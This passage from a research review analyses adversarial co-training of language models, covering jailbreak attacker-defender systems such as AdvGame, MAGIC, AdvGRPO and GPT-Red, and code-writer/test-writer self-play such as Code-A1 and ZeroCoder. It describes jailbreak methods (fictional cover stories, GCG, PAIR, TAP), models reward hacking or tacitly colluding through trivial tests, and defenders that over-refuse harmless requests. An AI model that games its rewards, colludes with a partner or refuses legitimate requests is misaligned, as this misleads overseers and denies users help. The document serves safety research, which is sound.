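The researchers trained separate adapters for three larger models. They then paired each trained role with the original model in the other role, using 100 harmful requests kept out of training.

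| Model | Original attacker and defender | Trained attacker, original defender | Original attacker, trained defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17.0% | 29.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 63.0% | 74.3% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5% | 17.3% | 4.6% |

Both roles improved against a partner that had not changed, which is better evidence than a falling success rate within the training pair. However, the judge for Qwen and Gemma was another copy of the same original model, so it may share the players' blind spots. The experiment also had no shared-weight version for comparison.

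On WildJailbreak, the defenders' refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma. Separate weights therefore don't remove the tendency to refuse. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that if the game scores only safety, refusing everything is still an equilibrium strategy when attacks take several messages. It proposes instead to find the most helpful defender among those that never allow a harmful outcome. The experiments approximate this by also training on harmless conversations.

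The follow-up's rewards are not exactly zero-sum either, but the paper works out the difference. It splits each payoff into a part U, which one player gains and the other loses, and a part C, which both receive:

attacker's payoff = U + C

defender's payoff = −U + C

C is 0 when an attack succeeds, 0.10 when it partly succeeds, −0.15 when the defender refuses a real attack and −0.50 when the attacker poses no real threat. The two payoffs add to 2C, so the pair loses 1.00 when the attacker poses no real threat, compared with 0.30 when the defender refuses a real attack. An extra reward term like this can therefore discourage the easy pattern in which a weak attacker meets a weak defence. But C also gives the pair a higher joint score when a real attack fully or partly succeeds than when the defender refuses it, so the defender's only reason to refuse comes from U, the opposing part of the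 payoffs.

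## Models that write both the code and the tests

Language models that write programs can train against models that write tests for those programs. A unit test gives a program an input and specifies the output it should return. The test writer is the attacker, because it looks for inputs on which the program fails, and the code writer is the defender. Running the program shows whether it passes the test, so no classifier has to decide whether an answer is harmful. But the test writer also supplies the expected output, and if that output is wrong, a correct program fails the test.

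Developers want models to write tests because good tests are scarce. Even carefully curated benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per question, according to Wang and colleagues, whose Code-A1 system (March 2026) trains a code model and a test model against each other. With so few tests, a faulty program can pass them all by coincidence.

### How trivial tests can pay

Trivial tests, which almost any program passes, always benefit the code writer, because it gets more reward when its programs pass. They also benefit a test writer that gets more reward when programs pass, much like Pollack and Blair's teacher whose payoff rises with the student's. A test writer that gets more reward when programs fail should avoid trivial tests, unless the same model also receives the code writer's reward.

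*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) gives two real tests that show the difference. The task is to count the sequences of N positive integers whose product is M. The first test uses N = 3 and M = 12, for which the correct count is 18. The second uses N = 1 and M = 1, for which the only possible sequence is a single 1. The model had written 16 programs, 8 of them correct. All 8 correct programs passed both tests. Only one of the 8 faulty programs passed the first test, but all 8 faulty programs passed the second.

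The table applies Code-A1's reward formula to these tests, assuming no stored tests from earlier rounds. The code writer's reward is the share of programs that pass. Half of the test writer's reward depends on whether the test is valid, and the other half on the share of programs that fail.

| Reward | Demanding test (3, 12) | Trivial test (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Code writer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Test writer | 0.72 | 0.50 |
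| Both roles together | 1.28 | 1.50 |

A separate test writer earns more with the demanding test, but a single model that receives both rewards earns more with the trivial one, because each extra program that passes raises the code writer's reward by twice as much as it lowers the test writer's. If the test writer's reward were only the share of programs that fail, the two rewards would always add up to 1, and the model would earn the same with either test.

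This argument holds only if training rewards a test when the program succeeds. If training scores tests only against other tests, a trivial test earns 0.50 whichever model wrote the program, and the incentive disappears. Shared weights can also produce conflicting gradients, which is a separate problem.

### Code-A1's separate models

Wang and colleagues started both models from the same Qwen2.5-Coder checkpoint and trained them on 9,688 hard programming questions, each with a reference solution. For each question, the code model wrote eight programs. The test model then read the question and one of the programs and wrote eight sets of five tests for it.

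The training program checks each test by running its input through the reference solution. It discards tests that cause an error or repeat another test in the set. If only the expected output is wrong, the program corrects it and keeps the test, but the test model gets no credit for validity. This prevents the test model from winning with tests that no correct program could pass.

Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed, and removes a test once later programs pass it often enough. The code model's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored tests and the new ones. The test model's reward is:

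½ · share of valid tests + ½ · [½ · (pass rate on stored tests − pass rate on new tests + 1)]

Suppose a program passes 40% of the stored tests. A valid set of new tests earns a reward of 0.60 if the tests are trivial and the program passes them all, but 0.80 if it passes only 20% of them. The stored tests also supply half of the code model's reward, which limits what it can gain from easy new tests.

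The table compares the code models' average accuracy on three programming benchmarks. In the self-play version, one model wrote both the code and the tests, and it saw only the question when writing the tests. The fixed tests came with the training questions. Wang and colleagues describe these tests as human-annotated, but the dataset, KodCode, is presented as synthetic, so people may not have written all of them.

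| Model size | Original model | Fixed tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3B | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7B | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, but its lead over self-play was only 0.33 points at 7B. Two identical training runs of Nunez and Najafirad's 7B system differed by 0.61 points on a different set of benchmarks, so a lead of this size could be due to chance.

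Most of the benefit remained when the test model stopped adapting. Wang and colleagues trained a new code model using a fixed set of tests from the trained 1.5B test model, and it reached 56.75%. That is higher than the score from training with the dataset's own tests and 0.20 points below full co-training.

### What the test writer sees

A test writer that reads the program can target its bugs. In one case, the code model had to write a program that finds every unique set of three numbers with a given sum, but the program returned some sets twice. It passed the dataset's tests and the untrained test model's tests. After training, the test model wrote lists full of repeated numbers, which exposed the bug.

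But a test writer that can see the program can also adapt its tests so that the program passes. Without a reference solution, it could work out what a faulty program returns and give that as the expected output. Hiding the program prevents this, but the tests then have to be generic because the test writer doesn't know which mistakes to look for. Code-A1 resolves the trade-off by showing the program to a separate model that gets a higher reward when the program fails.

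An ablation, which repeats training with one component removed, helps separate the effect of seeing the program from the effect of using two models. The table gives average code accuracy for the 1.5B models.

| Test writer | Sees only the question | Also sees the program |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the code writer | 55.88% | not reported |
| Separate model | 55.00% | 56.95% |

Letting a separate test model see the program added about 2 points. Using a separate model brought no benefit when the test writer saw only the question. Wang and colleagues hid the program in self-play as a precaution, so they did not report the result that would show whether a single model colludes with itself. For the danger of such collusion, they cite earlier research on models that tamper with their rewards.

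The claim that hidden programs lead to weaker tests also has mixed support. One way to measure a test's strength is to make small faulty changes to a correct program and count how many of the altered versions, called mutants, the test catches. With five attempts, the self-play model's tests caught more mutants than Code-A1's at all three model sizes (55.6% versus 53.1% at 7B, for example), but Code-A1's tests were more often valid. Standard mutants may understate the advantage of tests aimed at a particular program's bugs, though.

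Hiding the program also can't prevent mistakes that both roles share. A model that misreads a question may write a faulty program and, separately, a test that expects the same wrong answer. In *CoSPlay*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn of such agreement in a system that never changes the model's weights, so training incentives can't cause it there. Their method looks for tests that only a few programs pass and replaces the one with the least support, since agreement within a small minority may reflect a shared error.

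Some systems let the model see the program it is testing. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), one model reads its own candidate program before writing tests for it, and training then reinforces matching pairs of programs and tests. The model can therefore write tests that merely confirm the program. According to Nunez and Najafirad, the system selects tests by how many of the program's branches they run, which should filter out some trivial ones.

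### Rewards for telling programs apart

Other developers keep a single model and change how they reward its tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, in which one model writes both code and tests, but training scores its programs only on reference tests. Writing easy tests therefore can't raise its reward for code. A test that every correct program passes earns a point for each faulty program it rejects. Any other test loses a point for each faulty program it accepts.

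CoVer, Nunez and Najafirad's system, rewards a test for its information gain, which is how much its pattern of passes and failures reduces uncertainty about the share of reference tests that each program passes. The reward is zero if every program passes the test or if better programs tend to fail it. The table applies several rules to the two tests from the counting task.

| What the test writer earns | Demanding test | Trivial test |
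|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that pass | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 1 if every correct program passes | 1 | 1 |
| CURE's reward | 7 | 0 |
| CoVer's information gain | 0.685 | 0 |

In theory, the second rule rewards trivial and difficult tests equally, but in practice it favours trivial ones. A model is more likely to get the answer wrong for a difficult input. When that happens, correct programs fail the test and the model earns nothing.

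Nunez and Najafirad call the drift towards such tests "permissiveness collapse". When they replaced information gain with a reward for passing, the 7B model's average code accuracy fell from 35.94% to 33.91%, barely above the 33.51% it reached without learning to write tests. This suggests that a test writer trained with the wrong reward adds very little. But the paper defines the reward for passing as the first rule in the table in one place and as the second in another, and it does not report how many tests became trivial.

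### Training without reference solutions

The risk should be greatest when neither role has a reference to check against. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu et al., 2026) trains one model to write eight programs and eight tests per problem, and runs every program against every test. A selection rule then uses the results to pick the programs most likely to be correct. Those programs earn a reward of 1, and a test earns 1 if a program chosen at random from this group passes it. A test that any program would pass also earns 1, so *ZeroCoder* adds a reward for the share of mutants that a test catches.

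Without the mutant reward, training could settle into an equilibrium with trivial tests. If every program passes every test, the selection rule has no basis for preferring one program to another. All the tests earn the same reward, and so do all the programs if the rule selects every tied program. GRPO learns from reward differences within a group, so it then changes neither role. Fan and colleagues remove problems with such uniform results before training, but they check only once, so the filter can't catch tests that become trivial later.

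They also trained models without the mutant reward, using ten problems with known solutions to adjust the selection rule. The test score in the table is the average of validity and the share of mutants caught.

| Model | Code: original | No mutant reward | Full method | Tests: original | No mutant reward | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 18.0 | 19.2 | 21.1 | 17.6 | 44.8 | 46.0 |
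| Qwen3, 4B | 30.4 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 34.7 | 35.3 | 42.2 | 43.6 | 51.9 | 54.1 |

Removing the mutant reward eliminated almost all of the 7B model's improvement in code. Without that reward, the 4B model wrote worse tests after training than before. Fan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the test writer fell back on trivial tests. The combined test score can't confirm this, since it could fall either because tests caught fewer mutants or because fewer tests were valid.

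### Evidence of collusion

None of these papers clearly shows a single model learning to test its own programs leniently. The ZeroCoder result comes closest. Trivial tests would have benefited both the coding and testing roles without any need for deliberate coordination, and performance dropped as expected when nothing discouraged such tests. This result would fit the broad, outcome-based definition of tacit collusion if a count of trivial tests confirmed that they had spread.

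Trivial tests can also arise without collusion. When Wang and colleagues rewarded Code-A1's test model only for validity, not for making programs fail, it converged on trivial tests, and the code model's training reward rose misleadingly high. The two models had separate weights and rewards, so the test model was just optimising its own reward. Rewarding only difficulty made training unstable, and the test model's combined score for validity and mutants caught fell from 7.14 to 3.94.

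An attacker can set tasks that are too easy even when its reward discourages this. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. A valid bug that the model always or never repairs earns −0.8. For any other repair rate s, it earns 1 − 1.8s, so a bug with a repair rate of 10% earns 0.82 and one with a rate of 90% earns −0.62. With simple instructions, the model still produced mostly superficial one-line bugs, which taught it little. More specific instructions, such as to delete whole sections of code, worked better. The model also weakens the existing tests to hide each bug, but this is part of its assignment, and the training program restores the original tests before scoring a repair.

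One comparison counts against collusion. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trained a 1.5B model to write both programs and tests, and used its tests to choose among its programs. This raised accuracy on the benchmark LiveCodeBench from 20.63% to 27.47%, whereas trivial tests would have made the choice close to random. Tests from a model trained only to write tests raised accuracy to 25.94%, so joint training had not made the model's tests unusually lenient towards its own programs.

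Other work tries to prevent or detect collusion. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains its test writer and its repair model separately, partly to avoid "degenerate coordination", in which the two adapt to each other instead of to the task. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, recommends freezing a trained test writer and evaluating it on programs written by other families of code models, which would reveal tests that work only on the model it trained with.

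Tests that do tell programs apart can still miss bugs. About 13% of the programs that passed all 16 tests from CoVer's trained model were still wrong. One of these programs had to maintain two lists and sometimes copy one to the other, but after a copy it treated them as a single list, so changing one changed both. It passed every generated test but failed 4 of the 8 reference tests. The generated tests were all different, but none made a copy, changed one list and then checked the other.

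## Separate attackers and defenders trained together

Developers can avoid the conflicts of shared weights by training the attacker and the defender as separate models. The two models still adapt to each other, so they can settle at a point that leaves the defender weak.

Four recent systems take this approach. Paulus and colleagues at Meta released AdvGame in December 2025. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, from June 2026, describes Microsoft's AdvGRPO method, and OpenAI followed with GPT-Red in July. In each case, the developers tested their own system.

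| System | Update schedule | Attacker's starting point | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | Both models at every step | An ordinary chat model, or one with its refusals removed | One |
| MAGIC | Defender and attacker in turn, 15 steps each | A chat model fine-tuned on example attacks | One |
| AdvGRPO | Attacker and defender in turn, 10 steps each | A model already trained to attack | One |
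| GPT-Red | Both sides in every round | A strong reasoning model | Many |

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

AdvGame's attacker receives a plain request, harmful or harmless, and writes two new versions of it. The defender answers each version twice, and a judge model compares the two answers. It picks the more helpful answer if the request is harmless, and the one that better deflects, by offering safe information on a related subject, if the request is harmful.

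The judge then compares the two attacks by the winning answer to each, so an attack has to work against the better of the defender's two attempts. The attacker's goal is to make the defender answer a harmful request helpfully or deflect a harmless one. An attack that changes the meaning of the request always loses to one that keeps it.

These rewards are not zero-sum, because neither player gains when the defender writes gibberish. For illustration, give each player 1 for the outcome it wants and 0 otherwise:

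| Defender's answer to a harmful request | Attacker | Defender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe deflection | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both players benefit from avoiding gibberish, but in the choice between the two sensible answers, one player's gain is the other's loss. These rewards therefore don't favour pairing a weak attack with a weak defence, but the KL penalty can.

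Both models learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts. If w is the text the judge preferred and l the one it rejected, the loss is:

−log σ( β · [ log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

π is the probability the model now gives a text, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour w over l more strongly than the original model did. β is the strength of the KL penalty, which Paulus and colleagues set to 0.1.

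Pairwise comparisons offer some protection against a stall. GRPO provides no learning signal when all the attacks in a group get equal rewards, but a judge that has to pick a winner provides one even when both attacks fail. But if the two refusals are equally firm, the judge's choice is nearly random and the update is mostly noise.

Paulus and colleagues also argue that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. With the KL penalty, the defender's best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to:

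π₀(y) · e^(R(y) / β)

R(y) is the answer's reward. The attacker's best policy has the same form, and the two policies together form the equilibrium. Because there is only one equilibrium, the pair can't move from a competitive equilibrium to a collusive one.

This offers limited reassurance because the single equilibrium already reflects the KL penalties. The two-by-two example also had only one equilibrium once its penalties applied, and the defender was weak in it. The argument also assumes the defender knows whether the original request was harmful, but the trained defender has to infer this from the prompt.

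AdvGame updates both models at every step. To keep this stable, it generates each model's training texts using a running average of that model's recent weights, which changes more slowly than the weights themselves. Paulus and colleagues tested this and other choices by changing one at a time. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, used here with ready-made jailbreaks.

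| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 69.6% to 16.6% with an attacker that never improved at attacking, and to 8.5% with one that did, so most of the drop did not require a learning attacker. Removing the comparisons or the averaging did more damage than preventing the attacker from improving.

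Both models appeared to earn higher rewards during training when a judge scored answers one at a time than when a judge compared them, but the finished defender was weaker. Tacit collusion would produce the same pattern, with both models scoring well and an outsider benefiting. However, a different judge measured the rewards in each run, so the higher scores may only reflect a more lenient judge. Paulus and colleagues attribute the result to reward hacking.

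They also report that GRPO training was unstable, with erratic rewards that were especially low for the defender. They don't claim that GRPO always fails, and their evidence doesn't show that GRPO caused the instability, because the GRPO version also scored answers one at a time, which had weakened the DPO version too. The GRPO version still did better than DPO without averaging on two of the three tests. MAGIC and AdvGRPO both use GRPO, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that all its training variants were stable.

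Paulus and colleagues then tested the finished Qwen defender with adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target model. On HarmBench, PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time and TAP, which searches through a branching tree of prompts, succeeded 10.0% of the time. AdvGame's own attacker succeeded 11.3% of the time with ten attempts per request. If the attacker and defender had settled into tacit collusion during training, outside attacks should have done much better than AdvGame's attacker, but PAIR and TAP did not.

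GCG did better, at 25.3%. It uses the defender's gradients to find a string of characters, often unreadable, that makes an attack work. AdvGame's KL penalty keeps its attacker close to ordinary language, so the defender had little practice against such strings. Paulus and colleagues deliberately leave these strings out and suggest that a filter for unnatural text can catch them.

The results also depend on the model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama defender, the attack success rate on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. The same defender answered 69.9% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 98.8%, so some of its safety came from refusing more often.

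### Prompts that the attacker never sends

In a Nash equilibrium, the defender's replies to prompts that the attacker never sends can be poor, because those replies don't affect either player's score. If the attacker avoids hard attacks, as in the two-by-two example, the defender isn't trained to resist them.

Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium. In their model, the attacker sends a prompt and the defender reads it before replying. The defender must give its best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A defender that gives harmful answers to rare, hard prompts fails this requirement if safe answers would score higher. The concept suits safety work because an outsider can send prompts that the training partner avoids.

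It also leads to a stronger guarantee than the theorem of Liu and colleagues, in three steps:

1. For every prompt, some refusal or other safe answer scores at least 0, so the best available answer does too.
2. A defender that picks its answers at random reaches the highest possible average only if every answer it might give ties for the best score.
3. Every answer it might give therefore scores at least 0.

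This rules out the earlier example of a defender that answered one prompt harmfully 40% of the time, because that defender would score higher by giving the helpful answer every time.

MAGIC's defender earns these scores, according to a judge model called Qwen3Guard:

| Original request | Defender's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +0.5 |
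| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Safe, helpful answer | +1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −0.5 |

Only harmful answers score below 0, so a score of at least 0 means the judge considers the answer safe. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's score, plus 0.5 if the attacker follows the required format or minus 0.5 if it doesn't. MAGIC sets the KL penalty to zero. Once the attacker always follows the format, the two payoffs add to a constant, so the models can't increase their combined payoff by colluding. If MAGIC stalls, weak search is a more likely cause than collusion.

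However, these rewards also let the attacker gain by abandoning the attack, a form of attacker collapse through lost validity. The attacker's instructions require it to keep a harmful request harmful, but no reward term enforces this. Against a defender that refuses every harmful request, the attacker scores −1.5 before the format term. If it rewrites the request into something harmless and the defender answers, it scores −0.5.

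Training may not reach the target that the theorem describes. Wen and colleagues train the defender and the attacker in turn, for 15 steps each, freezing one while the other learns. The defender trains only on prompts the attacker wrote, so it resists other prompts only if what it learned carries over to them.

MAGIC did not reach a subgame perfect equilibrium, at which the judge, Qwen3Guard, would have rated no answers harmful. By the ratings of Qwen3Guard, which also set the training rewards, WildJailbreak attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 70.1% of the time before training and 19.8% afterwards. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 58.3% to 7.6%.

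Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, using 320 HarmBench requests. The attackers improved early on and the defenders adapted quickly. Later attackers found it harder to improve, and the contest settled into what the researchers call an equilibrium. Outside attacks could still break the finished 7-billion-parameter defender:

| Attack on HarmBench requests | Original model | After MAGIC |
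|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 25.6% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% |

A pair that has stopped improving while outside methods can still break the defender fits a comfortable equilibrium. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the outside methods can try many prompts per request and a different judge, GPT-4o, scored them. Wen and colleagues also stopped training at step 200 of a planned 300, so the models may still have been changing.

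Their ablations show what the learning attacker contributed:

| Training of the 7B defender | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Frozen, already trained attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary model as the attacker | 8.0% | 87.6% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |

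The full method let through more attacks than any other kind of training but refused the fewest harmless requests. In this test, training against a learning attacker made the defender less inclined to refuse, whereas in AdvGame it made the defender more resistant to attacks. The other ablations show that a low attack success rate can mislead on its own, since the defender trained without an attacker refused about half of the harmless look-alikes.

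### Training the attacker first

Co-training can stall at the start if the attacker is too weak. In AdvGRPO, when both models began untrained, the defender dominated because deflecting a weak attack is easier than discovering a strong one. Nearly all attacks then fail, so GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from.

Microsoft's researchers therefore begin by training the attacker alone. On requests kept out of training, this raised a 14-billion-parameter attacker's single-message success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 79.1%. A model that is willing to attack isn't necessarily good at it, since a Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded only 14.1% of the time.

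In MAGIC, the Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker on 8,800 example rewrites of 440 requests in 20 styles, with reasoning supplied by another language model. During co-training, the attacker began to combine styles it had learned separately. Wen and colleagues caution that what the attacker discovers depends heavily on this initial training and on the size of the model.

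AdvGRPO's judge rates each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is:

A = a · (c + d) / 200

The attacker also earns a smaller reward for a coherent prompt that keeps to its goal. The defender earns 1 − A on harmful requests and a · d / 100 on harmless ones, which make up half of each batch. Refusing everything therefore earns 0.5 on average, while refusing only harmful requests can earn close to 1. AdvGRPO puts each type of reward on a common scale before combining them, so no single type dominates.

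The researchers tested the effect of the attacker's head start by training defenders with and without it, with three 300-step runs for each condition. The table gives average attack success and the spread between runs.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Attacker without a head start | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
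| Switching roles after every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |

The head start improved the average on all three tests, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only three runs and their results varied widely. Switching roles after every step instead of every ten made little difference on WildJailbreak.

Training against a more capable attacker also seemed to make the defender more resistant to attacks. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the defender from 31.7% to 21.2%. The defender also became more cautious, answering 88.8% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks instead of 95.6%. Each figure comes from a single run.

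In a longer run, the attacker's reward started high, fell as the defender learned, then fluctuated and levelled off after about 500 steps. The researchers keep the defender from the start of this plateau because, they say, neither model improves after that point and further training risks overfitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

This nearly fits the definition of a comfortable equilibrium, since neither model was improving, yet DAN jailbreaks still succeeded about a quarter of the time. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that the attacker's lack of variety may explain this weakness. The KL penalty could also have contributed, because it was twice as strong for the attacker (0.1) as for the defender (0.05), but the ablations did not vary it. Without that test, the plateau could be due to either weak search or a reward that favours easy attacks.

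### Two failed attempts to restore variety

By the end of training, AdvGRPO's attacker almost always disguised its requests as material for a thriller or crime novel. The researchers tried two remedies that act on token entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next token is. They tested these on attackers trained alone against GPT-4.1, not in co-training.

One remedy adds a bonus for unpredictability (entropy) in the first five tokens of an attack, which usually determine its approach. The bonus applies only when entropy drops below a set level, and it grows when attacks are failing. The bonus was hard to tune. A maximum strength of 0.1 kept entropy at a moderate level, but at 0.15 the bonus overwhelmed the other rewards and the attacker wrote nonsense.

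The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), rescales token updates instead of adding a reward. It estimates whether each token's update would raise or lower entropy, then scales the updates so that the two effects cancel. The correction stayed small throughout training because the effects were already nearly balanced.

| Measure after 200 steps | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
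|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered their success rate by about 10 percentage points. The researchers read the attacks and found more kinds of cover story, such as documentaries and training courses, but the basic approach was still to place the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. OPEFO did not change the dominant approach.

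Both remedies act on the attacker's word choice, but an attacker can choose its words unpredictably and still tell the same kind of story every time. GRPO rewards whichever story works most reliably and gives the attacker no reason to try a different one. *Learning to Attack and Defend* proposes rewarding new strategies directly, giving the attacker varied instructions, adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training, or using a pool of defenders.

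### One attacker against many defenders

GPT-Red uses a pool of defenders because attackers often collapsed in preliminary self-play runs with a single defender. Wallace and colleagues found that defenders that strongly resist different types of attack give the attacker an incentive to search for each one's particular weaknesses.

A small example with invented success rates shows when this should work:

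| Kind of attack | Against defender 1 | Against defender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 35% | 35% | 35% |

An attacker that can't tell the defenders apart does best by always using C, so adding a second defender doesn't make its attacks more varied. An attacker that can test a draft first can use A against defender 1 and B against defender 2, and succeed half the time. A pool of defenders therefore makes attacks more varied only if the attacker can find out what works against the defender it faces.

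GPT-Red's attacker can do this because it tries drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. In a separate test with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that revising drafts in response to the defender worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. Revising drafts this way also makes a stall caused by weak search less likely.

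To check whether the attacker adapts to its opponent, the researchers trained an early version against nine frozen defenders. They then replayed the successful attacks found against each defender on the other eight. These attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. But an attacker that learned only one attack per defender would give the same result. The test therefore shows that attacks vary between defenders, but not whether they vary against any one defender. It also lacks an attacker trained against a single defender for comparison.

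Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers without training the defender. These attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on and were more likely to collapse. The paper gives no figures for this comparison or for the collapse with a single defender. Both findings agree with the narrowing that Perez and colleagues and Tava measured against frozen targets.

### Attack success that dips and recovers

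The best evidence against a stall comes from GPT-Red's controlled self-play experiments. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model trained only to be helpful, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5 model. The attack success rate fell when the defender learned to stop the current approach, then rose again when the attacker found another. The attacks started simple and became stronger and more complex later in training.

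If the pair had settled into a comfortable equilibrium, attack success would have stayed roughly level and the attacker would have had no reason to change its approach. The dips and recoveries in attack success show that the pair was still changing.

The same curve could come from a cycle in which the defender loses its resistance to an old attack and the attacker returns to it. To check, Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, and early attackers were weak throughout. Some early attackers should have done well again against later defenders if there had been a cycle, and later attackers would have stopped improving if training had stalled, as they did in MAGIC.

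The defender's resistance to prompt injections held out of training also rose fairly steadily. It ended higher than the resistance of defenders trained against frozen attackers, even when those attackers could revise their drafts.

However, these experiments had favourable conditions. The defender had to follow rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and the rewards in such tasks were often symmetric. The training game was therefore closer to zero-sum than in many other projects, and no language model had to judge whether an answer was harmful. The results are weaker evidence about jailbreak training that uses such a judge, and GPT-Red has had less of that training.

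Some recoveries may also reflect faults in the checks. Wallace and colleagues note that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous rules, under which a reasonable answer counts as a violation. An attacker that exploits such a rule raises its success rate without exposing a real weakness. The improvement on outside tests suggests that many of the attacks were genuine, but the published curve doesn't separate these from attacks that only exploited ambiguous rules.

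OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. That figure alone can't rule out a comfortable equilibrium, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition. Those attacks came from outside the training pair, but their writers had not adapted them to GPT-5.6.

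OpenAI kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks, some whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of GPT-5.6's training, then used them as harder tests. GPT-5.6's success rate on these tests was above 50% but no higher than 89%, so the defender still had failures from which both models could learn.

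## Which training setups favour a comfortable equilibrium, and how to detect one

The four systems that train separate attackers and defenders differ in several ways, including their rewards, judges, starting models and number of defenders, so comparing their results can't show which difference matters. Experiments that change one feature and keep the rest fixed are more informative, but researchers have run them for only some features.

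### Six factors compared

The table lists six features that could help a pair settle at a comfortable equilibrium.

| Factor | Riskier setting | Experiments that varied it | Where it only differs between cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the two rewards | Both models score better with weak attacks | Code-A1 and ZeroCoder, with different rewards for tests | Co-trained red-teaming models, with different KL penalties |
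| Strength of the attacker's search | The attacker rarely produces attacks that would work | Image classifiers, AdvGame, AdvGRPO, MAGIC and GPT-Red | Board-game programs |
| Shared weights | One set of weights plays both roles | Self-RedTeam against separate adapters; Code-A1 against self-play | Self-RedTeam against AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO |
| Number and variety of partners | One partner, or several similar ones | Image classifiers; GPT-Red, without published figures | AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO against GPT-Red |
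| Memory and horizon | Models remember past rounds and value later reward | Pricing agents | Pricing agents against red-teaming models |
| Quality of the judge | The judge misses real failures | AdvGame, with two kinds of judge | Code systems with and without reference solutions |

Most of these experiments measured how well the finished defender or code writer performed, not whether the pair had stopped changing. They can show that a factor affects performance, but a comfortable equilibrium is only one possible explanation.

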